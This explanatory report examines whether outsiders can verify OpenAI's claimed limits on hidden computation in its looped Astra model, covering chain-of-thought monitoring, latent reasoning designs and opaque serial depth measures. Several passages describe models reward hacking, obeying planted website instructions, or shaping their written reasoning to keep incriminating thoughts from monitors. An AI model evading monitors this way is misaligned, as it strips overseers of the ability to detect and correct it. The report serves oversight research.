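# Can outsiders verify an AI lab's limits on hidden computation when the model's design is secret?

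## What is latent computation, and why would a lab limit it?

Latent computation is computation that a language model carries out in internal numbers, without writing it down as text. Every language model does some, because producing each word takes many calculations. Designs differ in how much a model can compute before it has to produce text. The amount matters because the people who oversee AI systems can read the text but mostly can't read the calculations.

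A developer can claim to limit this amount while keeping the model's design secret. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to a press report about the new Astra model. He said the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Outsiders had to trust this claim or find a way to check it.

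### Tokens, layers and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers and passes them to the next. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's strongest models, a layer has two main parts. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. This whole run is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

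Within a forward pass, results move up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. A result that first appears at layer 90 can go back to layer 10 for more work only if the model writes a token, which the next forward pass takes in at the bottom layer. A transformer can therefore do many calculations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence, where each step needs the answer to the step before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the longest such sequence that doesn't pass through readable text.

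When a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to work through it in text. It writes an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. The text it writes for itself is called its chain of thought (CoT). *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, an explainer on the designs at issue, gives the example of a user who asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. OpenAI hides most of the chain of thought from users, but its staff and monitoring software can read it.

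### Running the same layers again

A designer who wants more calculation per token can add layers or run some of the existing layers more than once. In a four-layer model, data ordinarily pass through the layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. If the output of layer 3 goes back to layer 2, and that pair runs three times before the data go on to layer 4, the path becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model then does eight layers of processing while storing only four layers. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model built this way a looped transformer.

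If *p* layers come before the loop, *l* layers sit inside it, *c* layers come after it and the loop runs *r* times, the data pass through *p* + *r* × *l* + *c* layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) with two layers before the loop, four inside and two after. The model stores only eight layers, but with 32 runs of the loop the data pass through 132. During training they varied the number of runs at random, so that whoever operates the finished model can choose the number. The stored parameters alone therefore do not determine the model's effective depth, which is 36 layers at eight runs and 260 at 64.

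Other looped models repeat their layers a fixed number of times. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer passes in all. Looping saves the memory that extra layers would need but almost none of the arithmetic. In experiments the article reports, looping improved a model's results on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information it could memorise.

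A looped transformer still writes a token at the end of every forward pass. In that respect, a four-layer model looped twice is no more opaque than an ordinary eight-layer model, which designers could already build. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, illustrates the concern about looping with a developer who replaces a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice. The depth stays about the same, but the new design could easily go much deeper.

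Some designs go further and remove the text that normally links one forward pass to the next. The best-known early example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model converts the output of its last layer into a token, then converts the token back into numbers for the next pass. Coconut skips both conversions and uses the last layer's output directly as the next input. Special markers switch the model into and out of this latent mode. Hao and colleagues first trained it on examples of written reasoning, then replaced the earliest written steps with latent ones, stage by stage.

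They found that a latent step could hold several possible next moves at once, letting the model search among them instead of committing to one, as a written chain of thought would have. On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, Coconut beat written reasoning and used fewer tokens. Those tests used GPT-2, which was small and old even then. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) later reproduced the method on models up to Qwen3-4B, which has around four billion parameters, so this evidence concerns systems far below the frontier.

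A looped model runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token, which multiplies the depth of those layers by the number of runs. Coconut multiplies the depth of a whole forward pass by the number of latent steps, and it can take as many steps as the problem needs. A 100-layer model that took 1,000 latent steps would put its data through 100,000 layers without writing a word. Memory can have a similar effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model saves internal numbers from one session and uses them in the next, its layers and text length no longer limit the depth.

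### Why written reasoning is worth protecting

Labs have good engineering reasons to want latent reasoning, which many researchers call "neuralese". A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits of information, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this difference among the pressures towards such designs. Geiping and colleagues add that looped models need less memory than models that write at length, can learn from ordinary training data, and might capture reasoning that is hard to verbalise, such as spatial thinking.

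Labs also have some commercial reasons to limit latent computation. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, and a model that carries its state from each token to the next loses much of that advantage. Developers also use readable reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction and to detect misuse. But labs will act on these reasons only while they outweigh the commercial benefits of latent computation. *13 Arguments* doubts that labs would keep readable reasoning for long if latent models turned out to be much more capable.

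*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper of July 2025 by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), makes the safety case most fully. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Pachocki, co-wrote it on their own behalf, not their employers'. It starts from the observation that models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or obeyed malicious instructions planted on a website, often wrote that they were doing so in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch such misbehavior before the model acts, including some that the actions alone would not reveal.

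Korbak and colleagues give two explanations for why this works. First, on a hard enough task, a transformer has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. Second, models learned from human writing and tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit is the weaker protection, because training might erode it, and a model that had learned it was being observed might override it. A limit on latent computation preserves the need for written reasoning, because a model that can work out a complicated plan within a single forward pass doesn't have to write any of it down.

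Korbak and colleagues name several gaps in this argument. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their merely tending to. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning. The written reasoning may be incomplete, and heavy training on results alone may make it drift away from ordinary language, whatever the architecture. So the limit preserves one of the conditions for monitoring, but a model with very little latent computation could still be hard to monitor.

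*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* questions whether looping threatens that condition. It argues that more capable models have always needed fewer written steps because they make fewer mistakes, and that no strong evidence links looping to misleading reasoning. That reply seems fair where a loop doubles the depth, but it is less convincing for a design like Coconut, in which the written steps can disappear.

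Korbak and colleagues made fairly mild requests of developers. They recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers would publish the results, with methods and limitations, in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a developer that went ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people could not monitor might record that decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues did not call for a ban on such architectures or ask developers to publish their designs. They also warned that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could hinder better safety methods.

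### What a specification contains, and when labs stopped publishing it

Without the design, an outsider cannot calculate how much latent computation a model is able to do. The document that would settle it is an architectural specification, which gives the model's structure precisely enough to work out its depth. It would contain:

- the number of layers, their order and what each kind does
- the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and the number and size of its attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens
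- in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, how many of these "experts" there are and how many run per token
- the longest text the model can take in at once
- every loop, with the layers it repeats, the number of runs, and who or what can change that number
- any internal state that passes between tokens, sessions or copies of the model without becoming text
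- the vocabulary, including any tokens that have no ordinary meaning
- the settings under which the developer actually runs the model

Most of this information fits on a page. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the conventional items in a few paragraphs. The larger model has 36 layers, a width of 2,880, 128 experts per layer, of which four run for each token, 64 attention heads of size 64, a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 201,088. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software for bounding depth needs only the architecture, not the trained parameters, and runs in seconds.

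Labs used to publish such figures routinely. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, according to *mGPT* (2022), which describes a multilingual model built from OpenAI's published descriptions. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists eight models, the largest of which has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 96 attention heads per layer, and takes in 2,048 tokens. According to the paper, the architecture is the same as GPT-2's except for the attention pattern.

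Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 only as a "Transformer-style model". Citing competition and the safety implications of large models, it gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", hardware or training method. OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness. The gpt-oss card of 2025 did not mark a return to the old practice, because those models are open-weight and anyone can download them and read the design from the files.

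### What an outsider would have to establish

When a lab says it limits latent computation but withholds the specification, an outsider has to verify that the limit holds now, covers every relevant model, and will last. These three points follow the requests in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

For the limit to hold now, the model must have the stated depth as the lab actually runs it. If the lab bases its figure on eight runs of a loop but its own researchers use 64, the figure doesn't show that the limit holds.

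Coverage means which models the statement includes. A lab could tell the truth about its public model while its staff work with a much deeper one. Redwood Research therefore wants reports on all near-frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Research prototypes that reach that level count, even if the lab never releases them. Redwood's reasons are that public understanding has to keep up with new designs, and that a company can abandon a design more easily early in development.

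Measuring an existing model can't show whether the limit will last, because that depends on decisions the lab has yet to make. Redwood Research asks each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks endanger monitorability, what evidence would change its mind, and how it plans to weigh performance against readable reasoning. It also asks for new evidence and outside review about every six months, and possibly sooner if a new design makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper.

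## What has OpenAI said about Astra's design, and what has it left open?

The public learned about Astra's looped design from a leak. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth. Amir Efrati, the reporter, cited an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the launch, reproduces passages in which Efrati wrote that the technique improved Astra's performance but would also make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. He did not say this was necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself, but reported that people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry were concerned that developers might adopt the technique and push it much further.

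According to the article, OpenAI's method also resembled one that Geiping and colleagues had published, in which whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops. The article also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the method to keep the chain of thought legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the next day, highlights both details.

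### The alarm and the reply

Many AI safety researchers reacted before they knew how much looping Astra did. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company might have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected misaligned models to at least leave plenty of evidence in their chains of thought, and now feared that investigators would have to trust a model's own account of its thinking. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what "limiting" the technique meant.

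Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, dismissed much of the reaction as hype because looping only reuses layers. A researcher who posts as xuan made a similar argument, but promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to do about 100 forward passes' worth of work before each token.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke. He feared that confused reporting would set off "a race into unmonitorability". He wrote that the computation graphs of Astra and OpenAI's other "present frontier models" had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

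Larsen called this great news because the design was less bad than he had assumed and seemed to involve only a minor increase in opaque serial depth. He still thought it very important that companies go no further until they had better tools for alignment and for understanding models' internals. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought gradually moving to large numbers of loops would be very bad. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* concluded that xuan had been right.

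To their credit, these critics changed their minds quickly when they got a number. But the number came from OpenAI, whose conduct was in question, and none of them could check it. When Hashim's publication asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post.

Press coverage shows how easily people could misunderstand the design without a specification. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) described reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited the visibility of the model's outputs, but looping doesn't do that. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language, but Astra also writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read.

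### What "within a factor of two of GPT-4" leaves open

Pachocki did not define depth. It could mean the number of layers that data pass through, counting repeats, or the longest chain of individual operations. Redwood Research prefers to count operations, because "layer" is an informal term and new designs make it hard to say where one layer ends. The choice matters because, by Redwood's count, the open models Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. Pachocki's phrase "computation graph" suggests a count of operations, but he gave no figure that would settle which he meant.

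He also didn't say where the count starts and stops. If it covers only a single forward pass, it would miss the latent steps of a model like Coconut, or any internal state that a model carries from one session to the next. OpenAI staff denied that Astra is such a model. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's safety preparations, said the belief that OpenAI was using "neuralese models" was false. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that "this day is not today".

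Those denials make a Coconut-like design unlikely, unless OpenAI's researchers were misleading people. But it is hard to tell exactly what the denials rule out, because Korbak denied that OpenAI had trained a "recurrent" model in the same week that Pachocki declined to deny a report of "recurrent depth". Korbak presumably meant something stronger than a few loops, but outsiders have to guess what he would count as recurrent.

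A simpler problem with the comparison to GPT-4 is that OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. GPT-3 had 96 layers. If GPT-4 had the same number, and Pachocki was counting layers, Astra's data could pass through anywhere from 48 to 192 layers. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, the range would be 60 to 240.

Even if outsiders knew how many layers the data pass through in total, they could not work out the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four, assuming that it stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. If the whole stack repeats and the total is at most double GPT-4's depth, the stack can run at most four times. But if Astra instead stores 60 layers and repeats only four of them, 30 times, the data pass through 56 + 4 × 30 = 176 layers, which is also within a factor of two of a 96-layer GPT-4.

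In this hypothetical model, raising the number of runs from 30 to 300 would lengthen the path to 1,256 layers, about 13 times the assumed depth of GPT-4, without adding any parameters. It therefore matters whether Pachocki's figure is a maximum. Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but noted that it was consistent with a configurable "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could trivially turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at much greater depth and get better results, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the new architecture made it natural to increase depth massively in the next training run.

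An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed once training ends, but a developer can train a looped model with few loops to save compute and then try running it with more. It is unclear whether that would work for Astra. Geiping and colleagues' model did benefit from more loops than it usually had in training, but according to an AI-written literature summary in the same analysis, other looped models became unpredictable when run with more loops than they had trained on. Larger models have also tended to use fewer loops. Loopie, which the summary describes as the largest published looped model, has 20 billion parameters and runs its loop twice. The analysis's author finds this trend somewhat reassuring but had not read most of the papers, and none of them describes a model of Astra's size.

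Pachocki's word "present" means his claim doesn't cover later models. Even if it was accurate on 2 September, OpenAI could have started training a much deeper model the next day without breaking any promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, seems to have read the post this way, since he thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now".

It is also unclear which models count as "frontier models". The phrase covered at least one model the public couldn't use, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra when Pachocki wrote. He didn't say whether it covered every unreleased model, or research prototypes that OpenAI might never sell. Three weeks later, OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's safety documentation. It is unclear from the post whether the figure applied to them.

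Commentators disagree about how reassuring a factor of two is. In an explainer, Hashim treats it as good evidence that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one step. Redwood Research points out that depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that even a doubling through looping would equal years of normal progress. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving was even more sceptical. He had asked specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what computations of limited depth can do, and their shared view was that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. Irving argued that a limit in the hundreds would be a "fake bound". Existing models may already be past that point, so his objection applies as much to using GPT-4's depth as a standard as to Astra.

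Pachocki was writing a short social media post within hours of a leak, so nobody should expect an architectural specification. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who would neither confirm nor deny the report, argued that publishing technical methods helps other developers build equally capable models sooner, so any such disclosure should require an extraordinary public interest. That is a serious argument for withholding the number of loops or how OpenAI trained them, but a much weaker one for leaving "depth" undefined or not saying whether the figure is a maximum.

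### The system card

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a long safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The report's section on data and training describes filtered datasets and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but gives no layer count or loop count. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention architecture.

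The card addresses architecture when it discusses controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when told to. Astra is much better at this than Sol, which is bad for monitoring because a model with that skill could keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in controllability "are not differentially due to any architectural changes".

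This claim concerns only controllability, but extra depth would most directly affect what a model can do without writing anything. Astra improved greatly there too, and OpenAI found that the two changes were correlated, but it did not say how much of the second change came from the architecture. It also did not report a comparison of similar models with and without loops, which is the obvious experiment. Korbak made the broader claim on social media. He attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both architecture changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought as causes.

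Outsiders disagree with him about how much the evidence rules out. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that capability gains alone can't explain such a large decline, partly because OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas controllability increased in Astra. But that argument doesn't show that looping was the cause. The commentary also suggests that Astra's training data may have included text about chain-of-thought monitoring, or that OpenAI may have accidentally put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI could run experiments to distinguish these explanations, but outsiders would need access to the model's internals to do so.

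OpenAI also promised in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that the company did not explain how it might define that limit.

OpenAI would have to specify several things, including the measurement, before anyone could tell whether it had kept this promise. It tested monitors given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or the full record. Compared with Sol, Astra was generally harder to monitor from its chain of thought and from the full record, but easier to monitor from its actions alone. A company could therefore stay within a limit on one measure while its models got much worse on another. The word "further" also makes Astra the baseline, so the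 decline that prompted the promise doesn't count toward the limit.

OpenAI did not say what it would do if it refused to accept a decline. It might stop training a model, or withhold the model from customers while its own staff kept using it. OpenAI would also apparently decide when the exception for new evidence about alignment applies.

The promise in the card does not limit latent computation, and neither does Pachocki's post. OpenAI wrote in the same passage as the promise that monitoring could use the model's internal activity instead of its chain of thought. A future model could therefore do nearly all its reasoning in internal numbers and still satisfy the promise, if OpenAI judged that it had another way to monitor the model. This is somewhat reasonable, because people want to preserve monitoring, and depth is only one of the things that affect it.

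### The essay, and the details OpenAI promised

Pachocki had said in his post that he would write soon about why monitoring was getting weaker. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges during training, which blurs its rule against supervising the reasoning itself. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

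The essay gives no depth figure and doesn't discuss Astra's loops. That leaves a gap in the third reason, because looping could also make a model smarter without written reasoning. Pachocki may be right that pretraining accounts for the change, but readers can't separate its effect from that of looping using the essay alone.

Pachocki promised in the essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is broader than the card's promise, since it covers making models larger or training them for longer, but he named no condition that would trigger it. He also wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce safety standards across the industry, which suggests that he doesn't think OpenAI's own restraint is enough.

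Kahn reported another promise, that OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture, but Pachocki set no date. OpenAI revised the system card several times in September, and the change log lists clarified evaluations, corrected health scores and new appendices, but no architectural details. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published them elsewhere. In the card, OpenAI separately planned to share more "in the coming months" about its approach to monitorability, which it could do without describing the design.

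### What other labs have disclosed

Anthropic has also kept its architecture secret, and people were speculating that it had built a looped model months before the Astra leak. In April 2026, TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) covered the programmer Kye Gomez's attempt to reconstruct the design of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from published research. Gomez released working code for a looped transformer but did not claim to know whether Mythos was one. *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, a blog post about the project, noted that Anthropic had not published the architecture and had said "nothing official" about how the model worked. Gomez's code shows that someone could build such a model, which Geiping and colleagues had already shown, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic built.

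The rumour about Mythos never caused as much alarm as Astra did, probably because it was a guess rather than a claim from someone with inside knowledge. In September, a reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* still asked whether anyone had refuted the rumour or found better evidence.

According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought. This kind of mistake can make written reasoning less trustworthy in a model of any depth, so outsiders would want to know about a lab's training as well as its architecture.

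Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the concept of opaque serial depth, the basic tool for this debate. Redwood Research worked through the calculation for Gemma3-1B, a small Google model whose design is public, but could not do so for any company's closed models, whose depths it described as unknown. Nanda's comments about Astra were personal opinions about a competitor's model and gave no information about Gemini, Google's own closed model.

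By Redwood's count, the deepest open model that reasons in text has a depth of no more than 17,000 operations. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth, but this is only an expectation.

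## How can the amount of hidden computation be measured?

Pachocki compared the depths of two models without defining depth. Six months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already defined opaque serial depth precisely enough to calculate it, and about a week after his post Redwood Research published a more specific version. Anyone who has a model's specification can calculate its depth with either method. But the two methods' results differ by a factor of more than two on the same small model, and by far more on some unusual designs, so a depth figure means little unless the developer also names the method.

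### From a design to a number

To calculate opaque serial depth, one first draws the model's computation as a circuit, a diagram in which wires carry numbers between gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let each gate perform one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a fixed function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so gates that run in parallel don't add to it.

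A circuit for a long sum can be shallow because it can add many pairs of numbers at once. To add eight numbers, it adds four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two. This takes three steps, instead of the seven needed to add the numbers one at a time. In general, *n* numbers take log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, where log₂ *n* is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *n*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a fixed function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications in parallel, adds the results in two steps, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

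Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the depth of the shallowest one. It also has to limit the circuit's size, because a huge table listing the model's output for every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds. Each gives the depth of a known circuit, and a shallower one may exist.

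Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a whole answer by joining one copy of the circuit per token into a single large circuit. They mark the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the prompt and every token the model writes. They then follow the wires back from each of these points until they reach other readable points. The longest stretch they find is the opaque serial depth. This stretch is one forward pass in an ordinary transformer, however long the answer is, but it runs through all the latent steps in a model like Coconut.

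The measure is based on complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of very low depth can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, including some kinds of planning. A model of limited depth should therefore struggle to plan far ahead without writing anything down. But these results only describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so nobody can use them to work out what depth would be dangerous in a particular model.

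### Which points count as readable

Most of the disagreement is about which points to mark. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the user but suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or looking at how the developer trained the model. If training pushed the output at that point to imitate human writing, its words should mean roughly what they mean to people, though heavy training for other goals weakens that argument.

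The calculated depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on whether its intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a list of internal numbers for each position, which they can't. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth as 608,016 if these intermediate states don't count as readable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the ordinary Gemma model it derives from. If they do count, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

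Engels and colleagues then tried to show that the lower figure was fair. They restricted the internal numbers at each position to a mixture of the eight most likely tokens, or of the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. With this restriction, DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 real user prompts, most of the tokens above the 3% threshold either matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were close in meaning to it. This is fairly good evidence that this model does little hidden reasoning between steps. Engels and colleagues concede that the argument isn't conclusive and that a differently trained model could be much more opaque.

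Redwood Research counts DiffusionGemma as deep anyway. Its version, NLS depth, settles the question by rules about design and training, so that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. A point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The developer first trained the model to imitate material that people can understand, such as text, code or images, and the point started out producing that material.
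- The point can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose, such as one that ends the text.
- The developer has not altered the model to treat those tokens as some other type of data.

Redwood also states that training must not use backpropagation through the point, which it thinks already follows from these requirements. Backpropagation traces an error back through the network and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. If it ran through the tokens, it could turn them into a private code useful to the next layer.

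The third condition closes a loophole. If a developer trained a translator to turn a model's internal numbers into long passages of text and back, almost without loss, the model could reason in those numbers while appearing to pass everything through words. Redwood wouldn't count that text as readable, because training shaped it to encode the numbers, and its ordinary meaning could be irrelevant.

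The two groups' rules give opposite results for at least one published technique, which feeds a model a blend of several likely tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable because it still consists of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Redwood Research would not, because the model wasn't originally trained on such blends. If a model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its depth by Redwood's rules would be about 1,000 times its depth by Brown-Cohen's.

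Redwood also has to decide what belongs to the system. A text summary or text memory resets the count, but a memory stored as internal numbers does not. Redwood excludes ordinary training, but if a model updates its own parameters many times while answering, it counts those updates because they could carry information from the last layer back to the first. Redwood says this case is debatable.

### The formula, and a looped example

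For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the model's width, the context length is the number of tokens it takes in, and the brackets mean rounding up. Nearly all the depth comes from long sums. In each layer, the longest path includes three sums over the hidden size, one over the size of an attention head, one over the width of the feed-forward step and one over the tokens in the context, plus about eight small operations. The formula assumes an attention head of size 128, which takes seven steps to sum over. It also assumes that the feed-forward width is four times the hidden size, so summing over it takes two more steps than summing over the hidden size. Each layer's depth is therefore four sums over the hidden size, one over the context and a constant of 7 + 2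 + 8 = 17. The formula also assumes that attention in every layer covers the whole context.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, and Redwood's detailed hand count is 1,954. The close match is partly luck. Attention in 22 of the 26 layers covers only 512 tokens, which lowers the count, but the heads and feed-forward steps are larger than the formula assumes, which raises it.

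For the same model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator. They count a multiplication, an addition and an activation function as separate gates. Redwood lets one gate perform any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can often do all three. Redwood also treats some operations as parallel that they count one after another. The calculator leaves out further shortcuts, and its counts are about 28% higher than their hand counts across the Gemma 3 family.

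Suppose a model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model's depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. The developer can increase this depth without changing the weights by running some layers repeatedly. If 20 of the layers run three extra times, the data pass through 120 layers and the depth doubles to 10,320. If those 20 layers run 31 times in all, the data pass through 40 + 20 × 31 = 660 layers, for a depth of 56,760.

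The invented model would reach 200 layers and a depth of 17,200 on the eighth run of its loop, passing Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 for open models that reason in text. With 31 runs, it would be more than three times as deep as any of those open models.

Figures from different methods aren't directly comparable. Engels and colleagues report 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open mixture-of-experts model. This is above Redwood's ceiling of 17,000, but it comes from the automatic calculator, which also counts a sorting step that groups tokens by expert. The software uses the sort only for speed and undoes it afterwards, so it adds nothing to the model's reasoning. The calculator gives a lower figure, 13,750, for Gemma 4 31B, which is larger but doesn't use experts.

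### What the measure makes of OpenAI's claim

Applying the formula to "within a factor of two of GPT-4" requires assumptions about GPT-4's design. Suppose it had GPT-3's 96 layers and hidden size of 12,288, took in 8,192 tokens and used standard attention throughout. Each layer would contribute 4 × 14 + 13 + 17 = 86, coincidentally the same as in the invented model, for a total of 8,256. If Pachocki counted operations the way Redwood does, and the figure was a maximum, Astra's depth would be between 4,128 and 16,512. If GPT-4 had 120 layers instead, the upper limit would be 20,640.

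Under the first set of assumptions, the invented model compares with GPT-4 as follows:

| Runs of the 20-layer loop | Layers passed through | NLS depth | Multiple of assumed GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no looping) | 60 | 5,160 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 120 | 10,320 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 180 | 15,480 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 660 | 56,760 | 6.9 |

A developer could therefore run the loop up to seven times and still be within a factor of two. But if it used four runs for most tokens and 31 for a few hard ones, the claim would be true of typical use and false of the maximum. Redwood Research considers the maximum used in practice most important, but also values knowing the rough distribution and the greatest depth at which the model would readily work well. That last figure is relevant to Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI could increase the depth. DiffusionGemma has a similar gap between maximum and typical use. Engels and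 colleagues calculated its higher depth figure for the maximum of 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the depth to about a third.

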